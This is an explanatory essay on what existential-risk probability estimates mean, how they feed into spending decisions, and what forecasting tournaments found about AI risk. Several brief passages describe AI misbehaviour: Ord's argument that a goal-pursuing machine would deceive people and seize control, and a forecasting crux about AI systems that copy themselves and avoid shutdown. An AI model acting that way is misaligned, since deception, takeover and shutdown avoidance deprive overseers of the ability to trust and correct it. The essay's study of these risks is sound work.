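# Why the accuracy of existential risk estimates matters

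## What an existential risk estimate says

An existential risk is a chance that humanity will go extinct, or that some other event will permanently destroy most of humanity's potential. Possible causes include asteroids, supervolcanoes, nuclear war, climate change, pandemics and artificial intelligence (AI). The philosopher Nick Bostrom probably introduced the term in this sense in 2002, according to *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*, and a small academic field has since developed to study these risks.

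People who study existential risk often estimate how likely a catastrophe is. The best-known estimate comes from Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, whose book *The Precipice* (2020) put the total risk over the next hundred years at about one in six. Other people's estimates differ from his by orders of magnitude. Most recent ones concern AI and are called "P(doom)", meaning someone's probability that AI will cause human extinction or something comparable. The columnist Tim Harford, in *The problem with P(doom)* (2026), calls the term "suddenly mainstream". Estimates differ partly because people disagree about the risk and partly because they are estimating different things.

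### Extinction, existential catastrophe and global catastrophe

Even extinction, which looks like the simplest of these events, needs a careful definition. Humanity will die out eventually, if only because the universe will run down, so the worry is about early extinction. The philosopher Hilary Greaves also notes in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023) that the end of *Homo sapiens* need not be a loss if our descendants slowly evolved into another species.

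Existential catastrophe is a broader category than extinction. Ord defines it as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". This includes extinction, a nuclear war whose survivors live by subsistence farming and never rebuild a technological civilisation, and a world dictatorship able to stay in power permanently. Greaves would count the dictatorship even if it left a 1% chance of escape, because almost all of the future's expected value would already be gone.

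This definition depends on a value judgement about what humanity's potential is. Two people could agree on the odds of every war and plague and still disagree about the existential risk. ÓhÉigeartaigh's review of the field, *Extinction of the human species* (2025), reports critics' objection that most people alive would not share Bostrom's picture of a desirable future.

A global catastrophe is much less severe than extinction, and it has no settled threshold. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites one proposal of ten million deaths or ten trillion dollars of damage, and another of 10% of the world's population. Forecasting studies tend to use the 10% threshold, or roughly 800 million deaths today. The 1918 influenza fell short of 10%, on the usual estimates. Estimates for the two events differ greatly. In a 2022 forecasting tournament described in *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the median expert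 gave a 20% chance of a global catastrophe by 2100 and a 6% chance of extinction. Among "superforecasters", people with a proven record on short-range questions, the medians were 9% and 1%.

Writers often use "existential risk" and "extinction risk" interchangeably. In *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), Ord said he was not claiming that AI is an extinction risk, because a hostile system might keep people alive but take away their control over the future. Yet one of his interviewers had introduced his estimates as chances of human extinction. ÓhÉigeartaigh, who warns readers that he may use the terms interchangeably, also describes Ord's AI figure as a likelihood of extinction.

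### Event, cause, period and conditions

An existential risk estimate has a definite meaning only if its author specifies the event, its cause, the period covered, and what the author assumes people will do in the meantime. Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, wrote in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026) that he sees "about a 50% chance we all die" because of smarter-than-human AI. He specifies the event and the cause in that sentence, but no date.

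It can also be unclear which causes an estimate covers. The mathematician Timothy Gowers, in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), says he uses "x-risk" to mean only extinction by AI, whereas in older writing the abbreviation covers risks from any cause, including asteroids. Michael Aird, who studied Ord's figures in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, could not tell whether Ord's category of "unaligned artificial intelligence" includes a tyrant using an obedient AI, or an AI system that undermines nuclear deterrence without anyone intending it.

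The period matters more than a casual reader might think. Harford quotes Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, who puts the chance of AI killing everyone at more than 10% within a decade. Ord's one in six, about 17%, sounds worse. But it covers a century. If the risk were constant, a century's risk of $r$ would imply a risk per decade of

$$1-(1-r)^{1/10},$$

which for $r = 1/6$ is about 1.8%. So Hubinger's figure is more than five times Ord's, and the real gap is wider, because Hubinger is counting one cause and only the deaths of all humans. (Nobody thinks the risk really is constant, so this is only a way of putting two numbers on the same scale.)

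Ord dates an existential catastrophe to the point of no return, which may come well before anybody dies. For an approaching asteroid, that is the last moment when people could launch a mission to deflect it or start storing enough food. A climate catastrophe could therefore fall within the hundred years his estimates cover even if civilisation collapsed a century or two later.

Ord's estimate of one in six is unconditional, so it allows for his expectation that people will recognise the dangers and remove around half of the risk. Readers tend to take it as a forecast of what happens if the world carries on as it is, but he told Wiblin and colleagues that his figure for that case is about one in three. He prefers the unconditional number, partly because "business as usual" is hard to define. A campaigner who quotes one in three and another who quotes one in six might therefore hold the same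 view of the world.

His AI estimate depends on a different kind of condition, which the final figure doesn't show. He multiplied two judgements: a 50% chance that someone builds an AI more intelligent than humanity this century, and a 20% chance that we lose control of our future if they do.

$$0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.1$$

Somebody who says "one in five" and means "given that we build it" is agreeing with him.

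### Probability for something that has never happened

Existential risk estimates are credences, or degrees of belief. They cannot be observed frequencies, because nobody can rerun the century a thousand times and count the disasters. A person whose credence in a catastrophe is 10% considers it about as likely as drawing the one red ball from a bag of ten.

Greaves distinguishes credence from *evidential probability*, which is how strongly the available evidence supports a claim, regardless of what anyone believes. An estimate can be wrong about evidential probability, but it could hardly be wrong if it only reported its author's state of mind. Greaves grants that people's cognitive limits may make evidential probability hard to work out, and philosophers disagree about whether a body of evidence always supports exactly one number.

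There is evidence about extinction risk even though humans have never gone extinct. For natural risks, the best evidence is that humans have survived for about 2,000 centuries. If the risk of extinction had been 1% in each century, the chance of surviving this long would have been $0.99^{2000}$, or about one in 500 million. The natural risk must therefore be much smaller than 1% a century, and Ord concludes from the record that it is below about one in 2,000. This argument does not cover risks from technologies that are only a few decades old, and ÓhÉigeartaigh relays a warning that modern societies may be fragile in ways our ancestors were not.

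There is no track record for AI risk, so the method is to break the question into parts. Ord took his first factor, 50%, from what he understood to be the typical view among AI researchers. The other factor, the chance of losing control, is less certain. He told Wiblin and colleagues that a reasonable figure might lie anywhere from 5% to 95%, which would put the product anywhere from 2.5% to 47.5%.

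Arden Koehler, one of the interviewers, asked Ord why he didn't start from a sceptical position and move away from it only when the evidence was strong. Ord answered that demanding proof may be a useful rule for running a science, where false positives are harmful, but not for deciding what to believe. Someone who assumes a near-zero risk until proven otherwise has also picked a number. Koehler replied that if ignorance is alarming, we should be most alarmed by whatever we know least about, which is absurd. Ord conceded the point. He said AI stands out from other unknowns because of two positive arguments: that humans control the planet because of their mental abilities, and that a machine pursuing its own goals would have reason to deceive us and seize control. Without those arguments, he would worry a lot less. So much of his 10% depends on how strong one finds them.

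### Accuracy, precision, calibration and resilience

An estimate can be good or bad in several ways, and people run them together.

*Accuracy* is how close an estimate comes to the probability that the evidence supports or, over many forecasts, to what happened. For example, the chance that an asteroid more than ten kilometres across hits the Earth in an average century is about one in 1.5 million. But astronomers have plotted the paths of the known ones, and none is due to hit us in the next hundred years, so Ord puts the chance for this century at roughly a hundredth of the average. Using the long-run average for this century would therefore overstate the risk by a factor of about a hundred, even if the average was calculated correctly.

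*Precision* is how narrowly someone states the estimate. "16.7%" is more precise than "somewhere between 5% and 50%", but it may well be less accurate. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, once estimated that failure to align AI with human aims reduces the expected value of the future by about 10%. He added that he had made the number up and would give a different one if asked again. Aird (2020) recorded the remark in a database of such estimates, which lists the figure in a column of percentages.

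*Calibration* is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about ten of every hundred days when she gives a 10% chance of rain. Ord's table has far too few events for this test, as a reader pointed out in a comment on Aird's post, and most of them are very unlikely and far off. The best anyone can do is check a forecaster's calibration on other questions and hope it carries over to existential risks.

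*Resilience* is how stable the estimate would be if new evidence arrived. Suppose you assign a 50% chance of heads to each of two coins, one that you have flipped ten thousand times and a bent one that nobody has flipped. Ten heads in a row should barely change your estimate for the first coin but should change your estimate for the second a lot. Ord regards his large estimates as similar to the one for the bent coin. He told Wiblin and colleagues that his estimate for AI is an average over a broad range of possible values, and that a small amount of evidence could change his estimates most for the big, uncertain risks.

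### Ord's table

The estimates for separate causes are more informative than the total. 80,000 Hours' *The case for reducing existential risks* reproduces all of them. The last column below shows which way Ord thought four of the risks had moved by February 2024, when he revisited them in a talk.

| Cause of existential catastrophe | Chance in the next 100 years (2020) | Change by 2024 |
|---|---|---|
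| All natural risks (asteroids, supervolcanoes, exploding stars) | 1 in 10,000 | – |
| Naturally arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 | – |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | up |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | down |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 | – |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | mixed |
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 | mixed |
| Unforeseen human-made risks | 1 in 30 | – |
| Other human-made risks | 1 in 50 | – |
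| **Total** | **1 in 6** | – |

The entries add up to about 19%. Treating the risks as independent and counting a century with two disasters only once brings the total nearer to 18%, which rounds to one in six. AI accounts for more than half of the total. Nuclear war and climate change, the two dangers most people would name first, together account for about a hundredth of it.

Ord wrote that his numbers are meant to show "the right order of magnitude, rather than a more precise probability", and that each could easily be three times too high or too low. Applying the same factor to his total of one in six gives a range from one in 18 to one in two. Aird thought even a factor of three sounded too confident for such a subject, and noted that the error cannot be symmetrical, because a risk estimated at one in ten cannot be a hundred times larger but could easily be a hundred times smaller. Ord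 has also said that readers of his chapters need not accept his figures. He published them because describing the risks only as "serious" would leave readers guessing whether he meant one in a million or one in ten.

In the 2024 talk, *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord declined to give new numbers because he had rounded the old ones, usually to the nearest factor of ten, and none had moved that far. He instead described which way the risks had moved and why. Climate risk fell for two unrelated reasons. Emissions were running well below the worst pathway, partly because people had acted. Climate scientists had also narrowed the likely warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C, which makes the extreme outcomes less likely. The lower emissions reduced the danger itself, while the narrower range showed that the danger had been smaller all along. An estimate should respond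 to both, but only the narrower range shows that the earlier figure was too high.

He thought nuclear risk had risen because of Russia's invasion of Ukraine, the approaching end of the last arms-control treaty between Russia and the United States, and the withdrawal of a foundation that had supplied about 45% of the funding for work on nuclear peace. On pandemics, he weighed the rapid development of new vaccines against weak institutions and AI tools that might help people make pathogens. On AI, he saw the race between large companies as a bad sign and the new attention from governments as a good one. He also took some comfort in language models not being inherently agents, though he expected people to build agents out of them. He gave the talk nearly three years ago, and this is now the most outdated part of it.

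### Overestimates and exaggerations

A figure can be too high without anyone having done anything wrong. 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation that urges people to work on these risks, points out that researchers presumably enter the field because they already think the danger is large, so their estimates will tend to run high. Each of them may be reporting exactly what they believe, on the evidence they have. The skew comes from who is missing: people who looked at the same arguments, were unimpressed, and went off to do something else. (It can work in the other direction. The same article expects AI researchers to be too optimistic about a technology that pays their salaries.)

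A person exaggerates a risk by stating it as higher than they believe it to be, or higher than their evidence supports. Someone who knows that Ord's one in six includes futures with billions of people alive, but presents it as the chance that everybody dies, is exaggerating even though they quote the figure accurately. The public may be unable to tell an exaggeration from an honest overestimate, because both give them a figure that is too high. Better evidence or a wider range of estimators can correct an honest overestimate, but exaggeration depends on what people choose to say.

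These figures travel. A British prime minister quoted *The Precipice* at the United Nations, and an Australian politician, Andrew Leigh, brought up the one in six in a speech in Melbourne, as *Is there really a 1 in 6 chance of human extinction* (2023) recounts. Fodor (2020), in *Critical Review of The Precipice*, attacks the estimate because he sees it as the core of a larger thesis, that "we stand at a crucial moment in the history of our species". What hangs on getting such figures right comes down to three claims:

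1. Estimates of existential risk guide how people divide money and effort among causes, so inaccurate estimates send resources to the wrong places.
2. Advocates who exaggerate a risk lose credibility, and with it some of their power to get people to act on real dangers.
3. To say that existential risk is high today is a different claim from saying that our time is unique in history, and evidence for the one may not support the other.

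## How a risk estimate enters a spending decision

The claim that estimates guide money and effort rests on a short argument:

1. Money and skilled people are limited, so whatever one cause receives, another goes without.
2. They should go wherever the next dollar or hour does the most good.
3. The good done by preventing a catastrophe depends on how likely the catastrophe was.
4. An inaccurate estimate can therefore send money and people to the wrong place.

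A donor who pays for work on risks from AI or engineered pandemics could have used the money to save children's lives instead. More than four million young children die each year in low- and middle-income countries, most of them from preventable causes. GiveWell, an American non-profit, looks for the charities that save or improve the most lives per dollar. It raised 49% more in 2025 than the year before, but reported that "global needs still far exceed available resources" (GiveWell, 2026).

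Some people reject the second premise. A government may think it owes more to its own citizens than to foreigners, and some donors prefer a near-certain small success to a tiny chance of an enormous one.

The cost of saving the next life is what matters when deciding where to give, and it can differ from the average cost. GiveWell (2021) illustrates this with a hypothetical scenario in which the Against Malaria Foundation can hand out $1 million of mosquito nets where malaria is worst, saving 200 lives at $5,000 each. It can then hand out another $2 million of nets where malaria is rarer, saving 250 lives at $8,000 each. The average across the whole programme is about $6,700 a life, but early donors pay $5,000 and later donors pay $8,000.

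### From a probability to a cost per life

The third premise has a simple mathematical form. For a catastrophe that would kill everyone,

$$\text{expected lives saved} = p \times f \times N,$$

where $p$ is the probability of the catastrophe, $f$ is the share of that risk the spending removes, and $N$ is the number of people alive. "Expected" means an average over everything that might happen, weighted by probability. In nearly all of those cases the spending saves nobody, because no catastrophe was coming or because it comes anyway. In a few cases it saves everybody.

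Suppose that $1 billion would remove 1% of some extinction risk, in a world of 8.2 billion people. (Nobody knows of a billion dollars that would do exactly this. The 1% is there to keep the arithmetic easy.)

| Probability of extinction | Expected lives saved | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 82,000 | about $12,200 |
| 1% | 820,000 | about $1,220 |
| 10% | 8.2 million | about $122 |

Whether these are good prices depends on what else the money could buy. For grants made in 2022–2024, GiveWell's *Our Top Charities* gives costs per life saved from $3,500 for vitamin A supplements to $5,500 for mosquito nets. Dividing the $427 million that GiveWell directed in 2025 by the 86,000 lives it expects to save also gives about $5,000, although some of that money had other aims. So $5,000 is a fair round number, and at that price $1 billion saves 200,000 lives. Prevention does equally well when

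$$p = \frac{200{,}000}{0.01 \times 8.2\ \text{billion}} \approx 0.24\%.$$

A donor who wants to save the most lives should choose the charity if the risk is below the *break-even probability* of 0.24%, and prevention if it is above.

The exact cost of saving a life through the charity makes little difference. At $3,500 a life, the break-even probability is 0.35%, and at $5,500 it is 0.22%. The cost may also rise with more funding. In *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028*, an announcement by the funder Coefficient Giving, Otis Reid (2026) accepts that more funding lowers the marginal cost-effectiveness of GiveWell's grants. If saving the next life cost $8,000, the break-even probability would fall to 0.15%. These differences are small compared with the disagreements about existential risk, where estimates differ by factors of ten or a hundred.

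The decision also depends on how much of the risk the spending would remove. If $1 billion removed only 0.1% of the risk, the probability of catastrophe would have to be 2.4% for the spending to break even. If it removed 10%, the break-even probability would be 0.024%. The expected benefit depends on the probability multiplied by the share removed, so a tenfold error in either distorts it equally. A donor therefore needs a good estimate of both, although P(doom) gets more public attention.

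The formula includes only people alive today, so it puts no value on future generations. It also gives an expected life saved from extinction the same weight as one saved by a malaria programme, though the evidence for the malaria programme is much firmer.

### The value of a better estimate

If a donor thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 1%, the average is 0.55%. At that risk, prevention would save 451,000 expected lives, more than twice as many as the charity would. Without more information, the donor should pay for prevention.

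Now suppose somebody can tell the donor the true figure first. If it is 1%, the donor carries on and saves 820,000 expected lives. If it is 0.1%, the donor switches to the charity and saves 200,000 rather than 82,000. Averaging the two and subtracting what the donor would have achieved anyway gives

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(820{,}000) + \tfrac{1}{2}(200{,}000) - 451{,}000 = 59{,}000.$$

Decision theorists call this gain the *value of information*. At the charity's prices, saving 59,000 lives would cost $295 million, so it would be worth spending a lot on research to find the answer.

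Accuracy has value in this decision only if it could change the donor's choice. If the two possibilities were 1% and 10% instead, the value of information would be zero, because prevention would beat the charity either way. This is true even though the donor would be as uncertain as before in proportional terms and ten times as many lives would be in doubt.

Real research never fully settles such a question, and a partial answer may not help with a decision at all. Suppose the donor who is torn between 0.1% and 1% can use a study that identifies the right figure 80% of the time. If the study's answer is 0.1%, the donor should put 80% on 0.1% and 20% on 1%, for an average of 0.28%, which is still above break-even. The donor would fund prevention whatever the study found, so the study is worthless for this decision. If a study that is right 90% of the time gave the same answer, the average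 would fall to 0.19%, which is below break-even, and the donor would switch. That more accurate study would be worth about 22,000 lives.

In this example, underestimating the risk does more harm than overestimating it. A donor who acts on an estimate of 1% when the true risk is 0.1% forgoes 118,000 expected lives by passing over the charity, while one who acts on 0.1% when the true risk is 1% forgoes 620,000. The calculation already accounts for this difference, since the donor who was unsure between the two figures chose prevention because the higher one would mean so many deaths. Rounding the estimate up for safety would count those deaths twice.

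### A percentage of the risk, or percentage points

Some versions of this calculation seem to leave out the starting probability. Gowers, explaining why he agreed to advise an institute for mathematical work on AI safety, reasons that if mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction by AI by 0.1%, they would save over eight million lives in expectation. That is right if he means 0.1 percentage points, because a thousandth of 8.2 billion people is 8.2 million whatever the starting probability. If he means a thousandth of the risk, the answer would be 820,000 for a risk of 10% and 82,000 for a risk of 1%.

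An estimate of how many percentage points a project would take off a risk usually depends on how large the estimator thinks the risk is. A cut of 0.1 points is impossible if the risk is 0.05%, solves half the problem if it is 0.2%, and solves a hundredth of it if it is 10%. Anyone who could estimate the cut directly would not need to know the size of the risk, but it is hard to see how they would do it.

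### Whether a modest estimate is enough

Some people who want more spent on prevention think the argument over exact figures is a distraction. Neel Nanda's *Simplify EA Pitches to "Holy Shit, X-Risk"* (2022) gives advice on introducing newcomers to effective altruism, a movement of people who try to find out how to do the most good and then do it. Nanda, who had recently joined Anthropic, put the chance that AI would cause human extinction in his lifetime at 10–20%. But he thinks newcomers need only accept that the chance is at least 1% from AI, or at least 0.1% from biological risks. He aims low because every further claim gives a sceptical listener something else to reject. He adds that people already insist on bridges and planes with safety records far better than 0.1%.

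In the worked example, Nanda's 1% threshold easily justifies the spending, but his 0.1% threshold for biological risk does not, because saving a life would cost $12,200 and the charity does it for $5,000. To match the charity, the billion dollars would have to remove about 2.4% of the biological risk instead of 1%. It might, and Nanda believes these risks are tractable, but that is a separate claim that needs its own evidence. He also says a reasonable person could accept his arguments and still think that global poverty, climate change or factory farming is a bigger problem. His thresholds are a good reason to take the dangers seriously, which may be enough for a newcomer deciding whether to look into them, but they don't show that the next dollar should go to reducing those dangers.

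Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argue in more detail for the same attitude in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* They write that estimates "need not be perfectly accurate" for their conclusions to hold, and that it is often enough for the risks to exceed some low value. They deliberately give no weight to future generations, and use the kind of cost-benefit analysis that American agencies already apply to road safety.

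Shulman and Thornley begin with three of Ord's figures for the next hundred years: 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics, and 5% for a full-scale nuclear war. Ord puts the chance of a nuclear war from which humanity never recovers much lower, at one in 1,000. Treating the three risks as independent gives a 17% chance of at least one such disaster in a century, or about 1.85% in a decade. They assume that each disaster would kill at least five billion people. That would give the average American about a 1% chance of dying in one within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

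They then propose a ten-year programme that includes vaccine research, protective equipment, monitoring of waterways for new pathogens, arms control and AI safety research. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion and to reduce the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points. The benefit comes out as follows:

1. A cut of 0.1 points saves 181,500 American lives in expectation.
2. The US Department of Transportation's lowest figure for the "value of a statistical life" is $7 million. Economists derive such figures from what people will pay for small reductions in their risk of death. At that price the lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
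3. If the benefit arrives only after ten years, and the government discounts it at 7% a year, it is worth $646 billion today.

So the programme passes the cost-benefit test even on deliberately unfavourable assumptions. On the assumptions the paper describes as more reasonable (a 0.5-percentage-point cut in risk, a value of $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate), the benefits are more than 20 times the costs.

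How far the risk estimate could be off before the programme's costs exceeded its benefits depends on the assumptions used. A cut of 0.1 points is about a twentieth of a 1.85% risk. If the programme would remove the same share of a smaller risk, then on the unfavourable assumptions its costs and benefits balance at a risk of about 1.15% a decade, so an estimate only 1.6 times too high would reverse the verdict. On the favourable assumptions the balance point is 0.09%, and the estimate could be 20 times too high. Most of the difference comes from assumptions about how much good the programme would do, and Shulman and Thornley can rely on a rough probability only because they are fairly optimistic about that.

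A government's test for spending is also much easier to pass than a comparison with the best charities. Spending $400 billion to save 181,500 Americans costs $2.2 million per life. If we count the whole world and assume five billion deaths per catastrophe, the cost falls to about $80,000 per life if the spending cuts the risk by 0.1 percentage points, and $16,000 if it cuts it by 0.5. Both are well above the $5,000 at which the best charities save a life. This doesn't refute the case for the programme, since no charity could spend $400 billion and keep saving lives at $5,000 each, and the best parts of the programme must be cheaper than the average. But a probability of catastrophe can be high enough to justify spending by a finance ministry and still too low to justify a private donation, because ministries and donors have different alternative uses for their money.

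Shulman and Thornley want governments to fund every intervention that passes the test. An official following that rule would not need to rank the interventions, but she would still have to decide how big each one should be. If she knows only that the risk exceeds some low threshold, she can justify starting to spend but can't work out when to stop.

### How much to spend

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up nearly 4% of its GDP in response to a disease with a mortality rate of around 0.3%. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least that large. Jones admits there is little reason to think 4% was the right amount, so he builds a model to work out how much should be spent to reduce the risk from AI.

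People in the model divide their income between consumption and reducing the risk. AI poses a single risk of extinction at the end of a fixed period, normally ten years. With yearly spending $x$, measured as a share of GDP, the risk is

$$\delta(x) = (1-\varphi)\,\delta_0 + \varphi\,\delta_0\,e^{-\alpha x}.$$

Here $\delta_0$ is the risk if nobody spends anything, $\varphi$ is the share of it that money could ever remove, and $\alpha$ measures how well the money works. The exponential term builds in diminishing returns: the first dollars remove the most risk. The baseline values are:

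- The risk without spending is 1%.
- Unlimited spending could remove half of it.
- Spending one whole year's GDP would get rid of half of that removable part.
- The remaining life of an average American is worth $10 million, or around 180 years of consumption.
- Future generations count for nothing.

Spending is optimal when the last dollar is worth as much to people as consumption as it is in reduced risk. With Jones's functional forms, that happens when

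$$e^{\alpha x} = \alpha\,\varphi\,\delta_0\,V\,(1-x)^2,$$

where $V$ is the value today of the life people would have left after the ten years, about 120 years' worth of consumption. The factor $(1-x)^2$ reflects the rising pain of giving up more consumption. Changing only the risk produces these results:

| Risk of extinction without spending | Optimal spending each year |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | nothing |
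| 0.5% | 8.3% of GDP |
| 1% | 15.8% of GDP |
| 2% | 23.2% of GDP |

Spending becomes worthwhile at a risk of about 0.24%, which lies between the first two rows and is found by setting $x$ to zero in the equation. The match with the break-even probability in the charity example is a coincidence. Above this threshold, the budget rises quickly at first and then more slowly. Between 0.5% and 2%, each doubling of the risk adds seven or eight percentage points of GDP to the budget, and a risk of 10% would justify spending a little under 40% of GDP.

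An error therefore does the most damage near the threshold. Someone who believes the risk is 0.1% when it is really 0.5% will recommend spending nothing, when the optimal budget is a twelfth of the economy. By comparison, mistaking a 10% risk for a 1% risk leads to a budget that is too small by a factor of 2.5. Errors well above the threshold still involve large sums. Gilson (2026), in an article about the work for Stanford's business school, puts 1% of American GDP at more than $310 billion, so moving from a risk of 0.5% to one of 1% would add more than $2.3 trillion a year to the optimal budget. Both risk estimates are "modest", and either is enough to justify acting.

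Optimal spending depends as much on the other assumptions as on the probability. It would fall from 15.8% to 5.9% of GDP if money could remove only 20% of the risk, and to 7.2% if spending a year's GDP removed a fifth of the removable risk rather than half. Valuing a life at $5 million rather than $10 million has the same effect as halving the risk, because the equation uses only the product of the risk and the value of a life.

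Because these inputs are uncertain, Jones also ran the model ten million times with randomly drawn values, including a risk between 0% and 2%. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in about 65% of the runs, but it was zero in a third of them. When he raised the maximum risk to 10%, average spending rose to 20.7% and the share of runs with no spending fell to about 13%.

The 8.1% is an average of the budgets that would each be right if people knew the true values. A government has to pick one budget without knowing them, and the best choice may not equal that average. The input for how effectively spending reduces the risk is also little more than a guess, because nobody has ever spent trillions of dollars to prevent extinction. Jones told Gilson, "I can't tell you exactly what the right number is," but said it is far bigger than current spending. Most of his runs support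 that weaker claim. The model would need much better inputs, including a better estimate of the probability, to supply an actual budget.

### Different uses need different degrees of accuracy

Nanda wants a figure to get people's attention, while Jones needs one to put into an equation. In *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments*, Rowe and Beard (2018) distinguish three purposes a probability claim can serve and argue that these purposes require different degrees of accuracy.

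The most demanding use of a risk estimate is prediction, which includes cost-benefit analysis. An insurer, for example, may need to know how probable a disaster is, and knowing only that it is more probable than another disaster would not help.

Policymakers choosing between two dangers may only need to know which is likelier, and they can rank the two correctly even if both estimates are far too high. That ranking is enough to guide spending only if the dangers are about equally bad and equally easy to reduce. Suppose one extinction risk is 2% and another is 1%, and that $1 billion would remove a hundredth of the first or a twentieth of the second. With a world population of 8.2 billion, spending the money on the first risk would save 1.64 million expected lives, while spending it on the second would save 4.1 million.

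Coordination requires the least accuracy. People who disagree about a risk can often still agree on an upper or lower bound, and that may be enough for them to treat the risk as important and work together. For example, someone who estimates the risk at 5% and someone who estimates it at 50% can both accept Nanda's claim that it is "at least 1%".

Rowe and Beard warn that figures produced for one purpose are easy to misapply to another. They call a figure's use "in context" when it directly helps to assign resources, and "out of context" when someone quotes it to raise awareness or justify more research, for example. Ord thought each of his estimates could easily be off by a factor of three, which is accurate enough to show readers roughly how large the dangers are. Shulman and Thornley multiplied his figures together, converted them to a risk per decade and used the result to support a $400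 billion programme. They call such estimates a point of departure, "pending further investigation", and on their preferred assumptions the programme would still be justified despite a threefold error. On their unfavourable assumptions, an error of that size would be enough to make the programme unjustified if it removes a fixed share of the risk.

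## Whether present estimates are accurate enough to use

Comparing a risk estimate with a break-even probability is useful to a donor only if the estimate is informative. A forecaster who would say 1% regardless of the evidence does not help the donor. Researchers cannot score forecasts of human extinction, so they have tested forecasters indirectly. They have asked people with opposing views to argue for months to see whether their estimates converge, and have scored the same people on questions that resolve sooner.

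### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve forecasts, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, and the rest were experts on subjects such as AI or nuclear weapons. Over four stages they made their own forecasts, argued about them in teams and revised them. They could win money for accuracy and for written arguments that improved other people's forecasts.

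The organisers could not wait until 2100 to pay the winners, so they used *reciprocal scoring* for long-range questions. Each participant also predicted the other experts' and superforecasters' answers, and scored better the closer those predictions were. The hope is that the best way to predict what other careful people will answer is to look hard for the right answer.

Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives the medians below. Catastrophe means more than 10% of humans die within five years, and extinction means fewer than 5,000 people are left.

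| Risk from AI | Forecasters | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Global catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

On extinction by 2100 the AI experts' median is about eight times the superforecasters'. On extinction by 2030 it is 200 times as high.

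Months of argument barely changed this. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, find the lack of change hard to explain if participants weighed evidence as ideal reasoners would. They suspect that participants looked for confirmation of what they already believed, and did so more freely because they wouldn't face the embarrassment of being proved wrong for decades. As evidence, they note that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and overestimated how worried everyone else was.

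The format may also have been at fault. In comments under *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, one participant said they often waited more than a week for a teammate's feedback, and another repeatedly wanted to set up calls. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. 42% of the experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, so the expert medians partly reflect which experts signed up.

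The institute also found that the form of a question can matter more than who answers it. titotal's *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* quotes the result. When 912 college graduates were asked for the chance of human extinction by 2100, their median answer was 5%. In a follow-up survey, the researchers listed the odds of some unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked people to fill in the number in "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 15 million, 750,000 times lower. The effect is probably much smaller for experts and superforecasters, who are more used to probabilities, and many of the experts already had views on these questions. But it would have to be far smaller to be harmless, and the organisers did not run the same comparison on either group.

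The two groups agreed more closely about how to allocate resources. Both gave AI the largest share when asked to divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among different risks. The superforecasters did so even though they thought a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 was nearly twice as likely as an AI catastrophe. They put nuclear war first only when asked to divide $50 billion assuming no existing spending on any of the risks. Hadshar suggests that they saw AI as underfunded at the margin, regardless of what share of total funding it should ideally receive.

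Those questions only compared one catastrophic risk with another. The worked example compares preventing extinction with funding a malaria charity. If $1 billion removes 1% of an extinction risk, prevention is the better use of the money when the probability of extinction is above 0.24%. The experts' estimate of 3% for AI extinction by 2100 and the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% are both above that threshold. If the money removed only 0.1% of the risk, the threshold would be 2.4%, so prevention would be better on the experts' estimate and the charity would be better on the superforecasters'. Whether the disagreement affects the choice therefore depends on how much of the risk the money can remove.

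### Looking for the source of the disagreement

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with a smaller group, in a project published as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. It recruited 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. The concerned participants were experts recommended by Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by other effective altruists. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

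At the start, the median concerned participant gave a 25% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the median sceptic gave 0.10%. By the end, the figures were 20% and 0.12%. Many of those who changed their estimates did not attribute the change to the arguments they had heard.

Misunderstanding did not explain this, since each side could summarise the other's case well. They also agreed that powerful AI was probably coming. The sceptics gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant thinking tasks by 2100, and the concerned group gave 88%.

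Participants also looked for *cruxes*, questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers should bring the two sides closer. One of the best was whether evaluators would find AI systems with dangerous abilities such as copying themselves and avoiding shutdown. On average, the answer should close only about 5% of the gap, or roughly one percentage point out of more than twenty.

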